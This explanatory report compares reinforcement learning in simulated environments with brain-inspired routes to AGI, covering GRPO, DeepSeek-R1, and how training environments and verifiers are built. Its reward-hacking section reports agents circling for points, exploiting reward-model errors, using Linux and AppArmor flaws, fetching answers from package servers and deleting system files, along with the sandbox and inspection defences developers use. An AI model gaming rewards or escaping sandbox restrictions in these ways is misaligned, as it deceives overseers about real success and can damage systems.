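# Two routes to AGI: reinforcement learning in simulated environments and brain-inspired architectures

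## The two routes and the terms used to describe them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all cognitive work at the level of a human expert. Researchers disagree about how to build one. The leading AI companies train a model on very large datasets, mostly things that people wrote or recorded, and then have it practise tasks by trial and error in simulated environments. A smaller and more varied group copies the brain's structure or its way of learning, because the brain is the one undisputed example of general intelligence. The routes overlap because the brain also learns partly by trial and error, and the networks inside today's AI systems descend from a simplified model of a neuron from the 1950s.

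### What counts as AGI

Human-expert level is a standard for results. For example, an AI reaches it in tax accounting if a firm can give it a client's papers and file the return it produces with no more correction than a competent accountant's would need. AGI requires this level across nearly every kind of mental work, from contract law to circuit design. The definition excludes physical work such as plumbing.

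Other definitions are in use, and whether a model counts as AGI can depend on which one is chosen. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Its president, Greg Brockman, ended the September 2026 press call for the model GPT-6 Astra with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI unleashes Astra, its most capable and controversial model yet*. Two months later, Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship who tests new models, used a narrower definition, an AI that matches most experts on most of the mental tasks a person can do at a computer. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judged that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 only "almost" met even this easier definition.

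Mollick asked the model to rebuild a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The result covered all 35 major works on the reading list, and Mollick found no major errors when he checked it with the help of other AIs. But the first version was joyless and the second was a children's game with bells to ring, and the model detected neither problem by itself. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from her own research group, Epoch AI, and none met her standard for an employee. The best models of late 2026 match or beat experts at many single tasks, but still not at "nearly all" tasks.

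### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and world models

Pretraining means training a model to predict a very large body of mostly human-made data. For a language model the data is text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). Suppose a document contains the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris". The model receives the first five words and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections between its units, so that "Paris" gets a higher probability next time. In symbols, training lowers

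$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $x_t$ for the token at position $t$. Every token in every document supplies its own correct answer, so the method can absorb enormous amounts of material. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and over a million hours each of audio and video. Some of this is synthetic, the output of earlier models, which is why the definition has to say "mostly" human-made.

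Reinforcement learning (RL) works without a correct answer to copy. The model acts, receives a reward, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. It does this in an environment, a simulated setting with tasks and a way to score them. A programming environment might hold a broken piece of software: the model reads the files, edits them and runs the result, and a verifier (here, a set of automatic tests) returns 1 if the software now works and 0 if it does not. One complete attempt is a rollout. RL raises the expected reward

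$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}[R(\tau)],$$

where $\tau$ is a rollout, $\pi_\theta$ is the model's way of choosing actions and $R(\tau)$ is the reward. Nobody needs to know the solution beforehand as long as somebody can check it, so RL can lead to behaviour that appears nowhere in the human data. The price is thin information, since a rollout of a thousand steps may yield a single number. The score can also miss the point of the task. OpenAI researchers once watched RL agents in a boat-racing game drive in circles to scoop up points instead of finishing the race, a case of reward hacking.

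A world model is a learned model that predicts how a situation will change, including after an action. A person who sees a glass near the edge of a table can foresee what a nudge would do without trying it. In AI, the term covers quite different systems. Google's Genie 3 turns a text prompt into a photorealistic scene that an AI agent can move around in for a few minutes, so it also serves as an environment. Meta's V-JEPA 2 works inside a robot, which used it to move unfamiliar kinds of objects.

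Language models may also form world models without being designed to. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article from the news site Transformer, describes two experiments with conflicting results. In 2022, researchers trained a small GPT-style model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules, and found a representation of the board in its internal activity. In a later study, researchers trained transformers to give nearly flawless driving directions in New York City, but the map they recovered from the network contained nonsensical routes, so accurate prediction is weak evidence of an accurate world model.

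### Two questions that people run together

The dispute over routes to AGI involves two independent choices, though it often sounds like a single choice between scaling and the brain. The first is whether a system learns from data that people made or from its own experience. The second is whether engineers keep whatever designs improve with more data and computing power, or follow what the brain does.

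| Approach | Where the learning signal comes from | What guides the design |
|---|---|---|
| Current frontier models | Mostly human data, then reward from practice | Whatever improves with scale |
| From-scratch RL, such as AlphaZero | The system's own experience | Whatever improves with scale |
| Yann LeCun's world models | Video and other sensory data, then the system's own actions | Loose inspiration from the brain |
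| Steven Byrnes's brain-like AGI | The system's own experience | The brain's learning algorithm |
| Brain emulation | A brain that has already learned, then the copy's own experience | The wiring of that brain |

Frontier models have been moving along the first axis. At first, RL mostly meant people rewarding answers they liked. Models now spend much more of their training on tasks that can be checked automatically, and Transformer credits this practice with much of their recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use. Most of their knowledge still comes from pretraining. DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) is at the far end of this axis because a single algorithm, given only the rules, learned by self-play to beat specialised programs at several board games.

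LeCun's approach fits the first axis less neatly. His design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), learns to predict a compressed summary of a scene and discards detail such as the exact value of each pixel. It trains on recordings of the physical world, but people still have to make them, and startups now pay people to strap cameras to their foreheads while they cook and do laundry.

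The source of the signal affects safety as well as ability. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist who runs the research organisation Convergent Research, argues that a model pretrained on human writing picks up roughly normal human values. An RL system trained from scratch does not acquire values this way, and he thinks the field may have "dodged a bullet" by commercialising pretrained models first.

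On the second axis, the case for scale rests on the computer scientist Richard Sutton's Bitter Lesson, which holds that general methods that use a lot of computation have usually beaten attempts to build human thinking into a machine. In the 1970s, researchers asked doctors how they recognised bacterial infections and turned the replies into hundreds of if-then rules. The program lacked any knowledge the doctors could not put into words. Networks that learn from examples do not have this limit. The lesson is a strong argument against copying what people know, but a much weaker one against copying how they learn, because the brain's learning algorithm might itself be a general method that gains from more computation.

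Recent evidence also favours scale. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scores 95% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a new rule from a few examples. After GPT-5 launched, *Shots on Goal*, a blog survey of proposed paths to AGI, had called next-token prediction "dead" as a route, partly because the largest models did so badly on these puzzles. OpenAI credits RL as well as pretraining, so the result supports combining the two more than it supports prediction alone.

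The case for brain-inspired architectures is that people can learn from little experience. A learner in Florida can pass a driving test after 50 supervised hours at the wheel, while Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. The comparison somewhat understates the learner's experience, which includes sixteen years of looking at moving objects before starting to drive. Marblestone adds that people may be better only at learning what matters in a human world, not at learning in general. Built-in biases for faces and social life would be little help in predicting how a protein folds.

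A developer can combine the two routes. An RL agent with a world model can predict an action's result before taking it, which reduces blind guessing, though so far only in short, specific tasks. RL itself belongs partly to both routes. Sutton and Andrew Barto worked out the mathematics of one form of it, temporal difference learning, in the 1980s, years before anyone realised that the brain's dopamine system runs on the same algorithm. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), the report of a US workshop on brain-informed AI, suggests combining the routes another way, by giving a body to a model built on a large language model and letting it keep learning from the results of its actions.

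### How much like a brain?

"Brain-inspired architecture" means an AI design that borrows its parts, connections or learning rules from findings about the brain. Used loosely, the term covers all of deep learning, which grew out of the perceptron, a unit whose connection strengths change with experience. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt modelled it on neurons in the late 1950s. It helps to distinguish four degrees of resemblance to the brain.

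Loose inspiration means borrowing an idea from the brain and changing it freely. Matching modules is stricter, because the system must have parts that correspond to brain systems and divide the work in the same way. For example, a quick store for new facts might play the role of the hippocampus, and a slower learner of habits the role of the basal ganglia. The inner workings of each part may differ from biology. Matching circuits means also following the brain's wiring and learning rules inside those parts. Full emulation means copying one particular brain, neuron by neuron, closely enough that the simulation behaves as that brain would.

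The convolutional network, long the standard design for image recognition, clearly passes the first test. It slides small filters across an image, each responding to a local pattern such as an edge, and then pools neighbouring responses so that the edge's exact position matters less. Fellous and colleagues trace pooling to complex cells in the visual cortex, which respond to an edge anywhere within a small region. The network's layers also follow the order of processing in the visual cortex, so its modules correspond to some extent to the brain's. Its circuits do not, because the network applies identical weights at every position in the image, which no known mechanism in the brain does, and passes signals in only one direction, while the cortex has extensive feedback.

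The transformer, the architecture behind almost every large language model, is harder to classify. Its central operation, attention, lets each token draw information from the other tokens in proportion to their relevance. Fellous and colleagues liken this to contextual modulation, in which neighbouring circuits in the cortex alter the response to a new visual stimulus, but they concede that the likeness is rather abstract. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 to translate between languages, and they did not base its design on findings about the cortex. Attention therefore does not make the transformer brain-inspired in the sense used here, and its only link to the brain is the loose one that every neural network has through Rosenblatt's work.

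Fellous and colleagues point out that a transformer processes discrete tokens, while the brain processes signals that are continuous in space and time. A transformer also multiplies large, dense matrices, while neurons fire sparsely to save energy. They add that most current models are feedforward and keep no internal state. This is overstated for a language model reasoning at length, because each token it generates becomes part of its next input.

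At the most brain-like end of the scale, engineers have run an emulation of a fly's connectome, the map of its neurons and their connections, on Intel's Loihi 2 chips. They had to link many cores to hold it because each core has little memory. On the workshop's wish list, a human equivalent is more than twenty years away. So far, the most capable AI systems are in the group that resembles the brain least.

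### Who backs what

The frontier labs (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) back pretraining followed by RL. OpenAI has also hired Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the original transformer paper, to study new architectures. Mechanize, a startup, builds environments for the RL stage. David Silver, who led RL research at DeepMind until 2026, has raised over $1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence, where he wants to build intelligent systems through RL without imitating human data. Sutton, who supervised Silver's doctorate, also backs learning from experience and has proposed an agent design called OaK.

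Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects a future AI to use the same kind of learning algorithm as the human brain, and studies how to make such a system safe. LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, founded AMI Labs to build world models that predict the effects of actions. Jeff Hawkins, the inventor of the PalmPilot, thinks the neocortex consists of many parallel map-like models that vote on what they perceive, and wants to build AI the same way. Flapping Airplanes, a young research lab, is trying to train capable models on far less data, and treats the brain as proof that this is possible.

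### The strongest models of late 2026

The strongest public models are OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 family, and none of them leads on every test. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx's 206 professional tasks, in fields from chip design to law, but found it weak at software engineering. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a score of 49.1% on the coding test FrontierCode 2.0, against 41.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon, while Carbon leads on a test of business workflows by 53.9% to 51.4%. The published accounts of training are similar. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training on diverse datasets, then RL that teaches the model to write out a long chain of thought, try different strategies and recognise its mistakes. Anthropic trained Fable 5, the first model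 in 5.2's generation, on public internet data, other public and private datasets, and synthetic data. Google (2026) lists web documents, code, images, audio and video for Gemini's pretraining, and worked instructions, RL data and records of human preferences for the training that follows.

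## How reinforcement learning in a simulated environment trains a model

Reinforcement learning updates a model's weights based on its own attempts at a task. Frontier labs disclose little about this stage of training, so most public detail comes from developers that release their models' weights, especially the Chinese company DeepSeek.

### One coding task, from sandbox to score

*Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, a researcher's guide to building training tasks, divides an environment into five parts. It uses the example of a Linux server where a web service fails to start because its configuration file contains a mistake. The task specification is the instruction, here to get the service running. The state is whatever can change, here the files and programs inside a container, a sealed-off system that the model can damage without harming the computer it runs on. The tools are the shell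 commands the model can issue. The verifier checks the outcome, and the scaffold is the program that passes text between the model and the container.

A rollout begins when the scaffold gives the model the instruction. The model writes some reasoning and a command, perhaps one that prints the error log. The scaffold runs the command and adds the output to the model's input, and the model writes its next command. The whole history stays in the input, so each command can depend on everything before it. The model might find a wrong port number, edit the file, restart the service, and then fix a permission error that comes up. The rollout ends when the model marks the job as finished or reaches the step limit.

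The verifier then runs tests that the model never saw. For this task, it can send the service a request and return 1 if an answer comes back and 0 if not. Larger programming jobs need more extensive tests. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report on one of its latest models, describes using both "fail-to-pass" and "pass-to-pass" tests. The original code fails the fail-to-pass tests, and a correct solution passes them. The code passes the pass-to-pass tests at the start and must still pass them at the end, which catches a repair that breaks something else.

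The training system runs several rollouts of the same task, each in a fresh copy of the container. The rollouts differ because the model picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it assigns. Suppose two of eight rollouts get the service running.

### From scores to new weights

The training program now has eight numbers with which to adjust billions of weights. It cannot calculate how a small change in the weights would alter events inside the container, because a Linux system is not a smooth mathematical function. The policy gradient gets around this. The probability of a rollout is a product of the probabilities of the model's tokens and of the container's responses, and only the model's tokens depend on the weights. Since the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, the gradient of the expected reward is

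$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\Big],$$

where $a_t$ is the token that the model wrote at step $t$ and $h_t$ is all the text before it. Pretraining makes the next token of a human document more likely. The policy gradient does the same to tokens that the model wrote itself, in proportion to the reward they led to.

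Used raw, a reward of 0 or 1 is a poor guide. Failures contribute nothing, and a pass on an easy task counts as much as a pass on a hard one. DeepSeek's algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), instead compares attempts at the same task. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the formula for the advantage $A_i$, which replaces the raw reward of attempt $i$ in a group of $G$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

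If two of eight rollouts pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The normalized reward is (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, for a pass and (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58, for a failure. Training then pushes up the probability of every token in the two successful rollouts and pushes down the probability of every token in the six failures a third as strongly.

| Passes out of 8 | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
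|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success on a hard task has a large effect on the model's update, and so does a rare failure on an easy one. When all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so the top of the fraction is zero for each attempt. The standard deviation is zero too, so software usually adds a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero. The model learns nothing from such a group, even though running the group takes as much computing as any other.

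Two further terms keep the updates from going too far. One batch of rollouts feeds several small updates, so the later updates use attempts from slightly outdated weights. GRPO corrects for this with the ratio $\rho_i$, the attempt's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced it, and maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

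The clip removes any gain from using one batch to make a good attempt more than $1+\varepsilon$ times as likely as it was before. The last term penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, estimates the advantage with a second network, often about as large as the model, that predicts the final reward from a half-finished answer. The prediction is hard and the extra network takes a lot of memory, so DeepSeek uses the group's average reward instead.

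### Why pretraining comes first

This training works only if at least one attempt succeeds. Suppose the only correct answer is a particular string of 20 tokens, and an untrained network picks each token at random from a vocabulary of 50,000. Its chance of success is one in $50{,}000^{20}$, or about one in $10^{94}$, so no feasible amount of computing would produce a reward. If a pretrained model passes 1% of the time and makes 16 attempts at each of many such tasks, about 15% of the groups of attempts will contain a pass to learn from. Real tasks often accept many different answers, which improves the random network's odds, but it is still far too unlikely to produce a working program. Reinforcement learning without pretraining has succeeded mainly in games, where random play sometimes wins.

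Very large datasets supply that first 1%. DeepSeek pretrained V3-Base, the starting point for R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, including a lot of mathematics and code. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, training on so much written-out reasoning let the model produce plausible solutions, and RL could then select the good ones. Some of the web pages contained answers generated by OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may have learned part of its reasoning from those models.

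*Will we run out of data?* (2024), by Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, estimated that the stock of public human text was about 300 trillion tokens and that developers would be training on all of it between 2026 and 2032. DeepSeek's figures are consistent with that range. Its training data grew from 14.8 trillion tokens in December 2024 to 45 trillion for V4.1-Flash in September 2026, and would reach 300 trillion around 2029 if it kept tripling at that rate. This extrapolation is crude because the newer dataset includes images as well as text. Developers can also reuse documents or generate synthetic ones, so pretraining can continue after easy growth in human text ends.

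In *Kimi K2* (2025), the Chinese company Moonshot AI says that high-quality pretraining data is limited and that examples of agentic work, such as planning and using tools over many steps, are rare in natural data. People publish finished programs far more often than the commands and wrong guesses that led to them. A simulated environment can generate records of these intermediate steps.

### DeepSeek-R1

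OpenAI released o1, a model trained by RL to reason at length, in September 2024 but published little about its methods. DeepSeek gave the first detailed public account of this kind of training four months later. In its cleanest experiment, DeepSeek produced R1-Zero by applying RL to V3-Base without showing it any worked solutions. DeepSeek prompted the model only to give its reasoning and then an answer. For mathematics, the verifier compared the final answer with the known one, and for programming it ran the code against test cases. Responses in the right format earned a second reward of equal weight.

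Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each. After 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each question raised it to 86.7%. The model's responses also grew longer, and it more often checked its work or tried another method, though training did not reward these habits directly. Part of the gain came from raising the limit on response length, which DeepSeek doubled after about 8,200 steps. Both accuracy and response length jumped at that point.

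R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of its reasoning. To make R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned V3-Base on thousands of conversational examples of reasoning, then ran RL with an added reward for staying in one language. Next, it fine-tuned the model on a mixture of the model's own best solutions and other material, about 800,000 samples according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). A last round of RL covered general requests as well as reasoning.

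The gains from the extra training differed greatly by type of task. On AIME, the finished R1 scored 79.8%, barely better than R1-Zero. On ArenaHard, a set of open-ended requests, the score rose from 53.6 to 92.3. Accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, stayed at about 30%, so the extra training added almost no factual recall. Pretraining a larger network does improve recall. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that a base model with 1.6 trillion parameters correctly answered 55.2% of a verified version of SimpleQA, against 30.1% for a base model with 284 billion parameters and almost as much training text.

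R1's success does not show whether RL taught the model new ways to reason or made it use what it already knew more reliably. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 48,000 mathematics problems with GRPO and compared its solutions before and after training. On 240 questions, the average number of distinct methods the model used per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a method that appeared in none of the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. The base model might use some of these methods if given another hundred attempts, so 12.7% is closer to an upper bound on the share of responses with new methods than a measurement of it.

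Their measurements with more attempts support the same conclusion. Most often, especially in mathematics, RL raised Pass@1 (success on a single attempt) but lowered Pass@1024 (the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts). RL had made the model favour some methods so strongly that it rarely tried the unusual ones that some problems need. On BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the base model almost never solved, both scores rose, Pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and Pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. RL at this scale seems mostly to change how often the model uses methods it already has. That can still help it solve more problems in practice, because a method it uses only once in a thousand attempts is of little use.

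### What had changed by 2026

DeepSeek has hardly changed the algorithm since R1. It kept GRPO for V4, with settings close to R1's, and introduced no new training algorithm for V4.1-Flash. It credits "essentially all of the observed gains" from this stage to larger, more varied and more checkable sets of tasks and environments. These results show that R1's recipe could still produce large gains, but DeepSeek held the algorithm fixed, so they don't show what a better one would have added.

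R1 mostly answered self-contained questions and could not use a search engine or a calculator. DeepSeek had done little RL on software engineering because the tests took too long to run, and R1 improved only modestly on V3 in that area. Newer models instead practise long jobs in sandboxes, and training V4.1-Flash took millions of sandboxes running at once. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes RL on general, agentic and coding tasks for a model that was easily the strongest open-weight model when Moonshot released it in July. Training and evaluating it took 51 million sandboxes, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, an engineer's reading of the technical report. A sandbox can sit idle about 98% of the time while the model writes, so Moonshot built software that pauses each one in about a tenth of a second and frees its processor and memory.

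Developers now also train several specialists and combine them. Moonshot trained nine versions of K3, one for each pairing of three domains with three levels of reasoning effort, and DeepSeek used more than ten specialists for V4. Both then distilled the specialists into a single model. In this method, the student model writes its own rollouts, and the specialist for that kind of task scores each token by how likely the specialist was to write it. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of six fully open models, instead merged the specialists' weights for the largest model and repaired the merged model with fine-tuning. DeepSeek prefers distillation because merging weights often makes a model worse.

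### When success is rare

GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. If the model fixes the web service after 30 commands and 10 of them were useless, training reinforces those 10 too. These errors average out over many rollouts, but longer tasks need more rollouts. Hard tasks also produce many groups in which every attempt fails.

Developers deal with this partly by choosing which tasks to train on. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* describes how the makers of Endless Terminals, a generator of command-line tasks, had a frontier model attempt each task 16 times and kept only those it solved at least once. This removed about half the tasks that had reached this step. Developers also drop tasks that the model in training always solves, and some aim for a success rate near 50%, where rewards vary most.

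It also helps to fine-tune the model before RL on successful rollouts from a stronger model, until it uses the command format reliably and passes some tasks. In the Endless Terminals experiments, RL without this step barely improved a small model. Too much fine-tuning, however, makes the model's attempts so similar that RL has few differences to learn from. Distillation from a specialist model also eases the shortage of feedback because it scores every token, while a verifier gives one score for the whole rollout.

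All of these remedies work only if the model can already do the task at least occasionally. The Endless Terminals filter removes the problems that no available model can solve. For those problems, a developer has to find easier versions or intermediate steps that can earn a reward, or wait for a better base model.

### Tasks with no answer key

Tests can check whether a web service responds, but not whether an essay is good. For general requests, DeepSeek trained R1 using a reward model, a network that predicts which of two responses is better. The reward model was trained on 66,000 pairs of responses. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the order shuffled so that position would not affect the result. The longer RL ran with this kind of reward, the more R1 learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final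 round's 1,700 steps. This limited the exploitation but did not make the reward model more accurate.

The main newer way to score open-ended tasks is a rubric grader, a language model that reads a list of criteria and reasons about the response before scoring it. For V4, DeepSeek replaced its old reward models with this method. It had the model in training do the grading and used RL to improve the model's judgement as well as its answers. DeepSeek calls the scores "highly robust" but gives no error rates. A model grading its own work may overlook the faults it tends to commit. Moonshot took a similar approach for *Kimi K2*, using a self-critique rubric for open-ended tasks and verifiable rewards elsewhere.

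Combining the two kinds of check on one task is safer. Suppose a model handles a shop's returns. A program first checks that the refund is in the database. If it is, a grader awards points for how the model spoke to the customer, so a charming message cannot make up for a missing refund. This method only works when a program can check some part of the task, and a program can check very little of an essay.

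Scores on open-ended benchmarks are weak evidence that these methods work. GPT-4 scored the answers behind R1's large gain on ArenaHard, and an AI judge can share the blind spots of an AI grader used in training. Claude Fable 5.2 built Ethan Mollick a literature course that was accurate but joyless, which suggests that judging quality remains harder than checking facts.

### Reward hacking

Verifiers can fail even when success seems easy to define. In *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei explained why OpenAI's agent drove in circles in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course but not for progress around it, and three targets in one lagoon kept reappearing. The agent stayed in the lagoon and scored about 20% more than human players on average, even though it caught fire and rammed other boats.

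GRPO would reward such a discovery like any other success. If the two passing attempts at the web-service task had passed by tampering with the test instead of repairing the service, each would still have received +1.73, and the model would have tampered more often in the next round. For this reason, DeepSeek scored R1's reasoning tasks with fixed rules, which are harder to exploit than neural reward models.

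A model that can run commands may find ways to hack its reward anywhere on the computer. DeepSeek "frequently" observed such attempts while training V4.1-Flash. Some agents exploited recently disclosed security flaws in Linux, including one in AppArmor, a component that restricts what programs may do. Others obtained answers through the servers that supply software packages. Agents also deleted essential system files, and sometimes the entire file system. DeepSeek regards at least some of these deletions as accidental.

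DeepSeek responded by giving each sandbox its own AppArmor restrictions and tighter network rules. If an agent crashes its environment, the rollout counts as a failure, so GRPO discourages the behaviour whenever another attempt in the group succeeds. Before training on a task, DeepSeek has one AI agent remove traces of the solution, several others attempt the task, and an independent inspector read their rollouts for ways to cheat.

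Moonshot designed K3's rewards on the assumption that the model would cheat. In one set of tasks, the model has to write fast programs for graphics chips. The verifier checks speed and correctness, and penalises tricks such as storing answers to repeated inputs or cutting numerical precision. The model earns no reward on a web-development task if it fakes the finished product. Moonshot can also run the scoring in a disposable copy of the sandbox, so the checks cannot disturb the original.

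These measures block the tricks developers know about, but DeepSeek saw frequent attempts despite its inspections. Neither company's account of the measures includes a rate of hacking before and after them. Such a rate would also be hard to interpret, because the training records count a hack that fools the verifier as a success.

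## Where training environments come from and what they cost

Pretraining could draw on the internet, but there was no comparable stock of tasks with working verifiers, so developers have to make most of them. In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued in an essay that environments could become a bottleneck on the way to AGI. People had expected chess, Go and StarCraft to require general intelligence, but each time researchers built a program that was good at one game. Ngo's pessimistic interpretation, the "hard paths hypothesis", is that very few environments, even complicated ones with many tasks, push a learner towards general intelligence instead of a set of narrow skills. He wrote that human evolution is weak evidence against this, because only creatures whose environment produced general intelligence could ask the question.

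One critic replied that a lack of good simulators was never what kept people from solving Go. Ngo conceded that his claim was much weaker for 2020 than for the coming decades. The claim came true about five years later. Barber and Denain gathered the views of 18 people at environment startups and AI developers for Epoch AI in early 2026, and they call creating tasks and environments "a key bottleneck".

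### Tasks built by hand or taken from real code

Mechanize compares a task to a take-home test for job applicants. One engineer thinks of the task, writes the prompt and builds the grader, which combines ordinary tests with a rubric for an AI judge. This takes about a week, mostly to make the grader fair and consistent. Mechanize describes a bad grader that checks for a parameter name the model could not have known. In another case, the prompt asks the model to push its work to the main branch. The model makes its own copy of the repository and pushes to the main branch there, but the grader checks the original and gives the work a zero regardless of its quality.

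Existing code is a cheaper source of training environments. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes how SWE-rebench turns code changes on GitHub into tasks. An AI model works out how to install each project, and a program then confirms that the change comes with at least one test that fails before the change and passes after it. Of 450,000 changes, 21,336 (less than 5%) became tasks. SWE-smith gets more tasks from each project by planting bugs in working code. Both pipelines are limited by their reliance on the original programmers' tests, which a clumsy repair can pass as easily as an elegant one.

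### Copies of software and workplaces

To train agents for office work, developers copy the software that offices use. A copied website costs about $20,000, according to Kourabi and Patel, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees put a high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack at around $300,000. The price is easier to justify because one copy can support hundreds of tasks. Spread over 200 tasks, a $20,000 website adds $100 to the cost of each, not including the cost of writing the prompt and grader.

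Many of the website copies used for training are poor. A lab researcher told Barber and Denain that what everyone does is "vibe code a buggy website which isn't useful". An agent trained on such a site learns its bugs, so Microsoft Research's *Echoverse* (2026) prioritizes the fidelity of environments over their number.

Some startups now simulate whole jobs. *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Plato pays professionals to rebuild their own work in fields such as accounting, customer support and healthcare administration. Plato scores both the agent's result and how the agent reached it, including whether it followed the rules. Professionals know about exceptions that come up in practice and that a programmer copying the screens would miss, but the simulated office still contains only the exceptions that somebody remembered to include.

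### Replication training

Mechanize's founders proposed replication training as a way to get many hard tasks without inventing each one. The model has to rebuild an existing program, and a verifier checks whether the copy behaves exactly like the original. *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) suggests starting with simple command-line tools and moving on to websites, professional software and games. Software is abundant on the internet, as text is, and running the original program gives the correct output for any input. The founders acknowledge that good tests still take a lot of engineering and that programmers seldom need an exact copy of existing software.

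*ProgramGym* (Yang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) automated the idea. AI agents started from 30,459 GitHub repositories and produced 1,648 environments. Each has a working program that the model can run but not read, the program's documentation, and about 400 tests. Building an environment took 83 million tokens on average. The pipeline throws out any test that the original program fails, that gives different results on repeated runs, or that a dummy program can pass.

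The researchers used these environments for fine-tuning rather than RL. They had a stronger model attempt the tasks, then fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter model on the attempts that passed enough tests. This raised the share of tests it passed on a separate program-copying benchmark from 34.9% to 42.8%. But a better scaffold, which splits the work between an analyst and an implementer, raised the original model's score to 55.7%, and the fine-tuned model scored only half a percentage point higher with the same scaffold. Almost no attempt reproduced a whole program. So far, these results are stronger evidence that AI can build replication environments than that training in them makes a model better at programming.

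Frontier models can rebuild much larger programs. *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that Epoch AI built with the evaluation group METR, contains 25 programs, including gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree in 14 hours for $251, passing 2,000 of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI thinks a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The original code may have been in the model's pretraining data, which is a problem for any replication task based on open-source software. However, models also rebuilt several programs that they showed no sign of having memorised.

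### Environments written by AI

A language model can also create an entire environment from scratch, including the application, its data, the tasks and the verifier. *AgentOmnia* (2026) describes 5,018 such environments with more than 255,000 tools in total. Environments made this way cost much less each, but the main problem becomes that many of them don't work.

*Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) found that only 48.6% of the tasks in raw AI-written simulated websites could be carried out at all. Training treats failures on the impossible tasks like any other failures, even though the agent did nothing wrong. After the researchers checked and repaired the sites, agents trained in them learned faster and did better on sites they had not seen.

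The verifier is harder to get right than the website. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 19 models write verifiers for 222 tasks, then tested the verifiers on correct solutions, including unusual ones, and on attempts to cheat. Scores ranged from 10.6 to 62.1 on a measure that weights accepting good work and rejecting bad work equally. The verifiers were consistently better at rejecting bad work than at accepting good work, and most of the wrongful rejections analysed came from verifiers that accepted no tested solution to their task. A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from such a task. The models that wrote the verifiers missed these faults because they tested them on solutions built on the same mistaken assumptions, or never confirmed that any correct solution passed.

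### Generated worlds and rebuilt rooms

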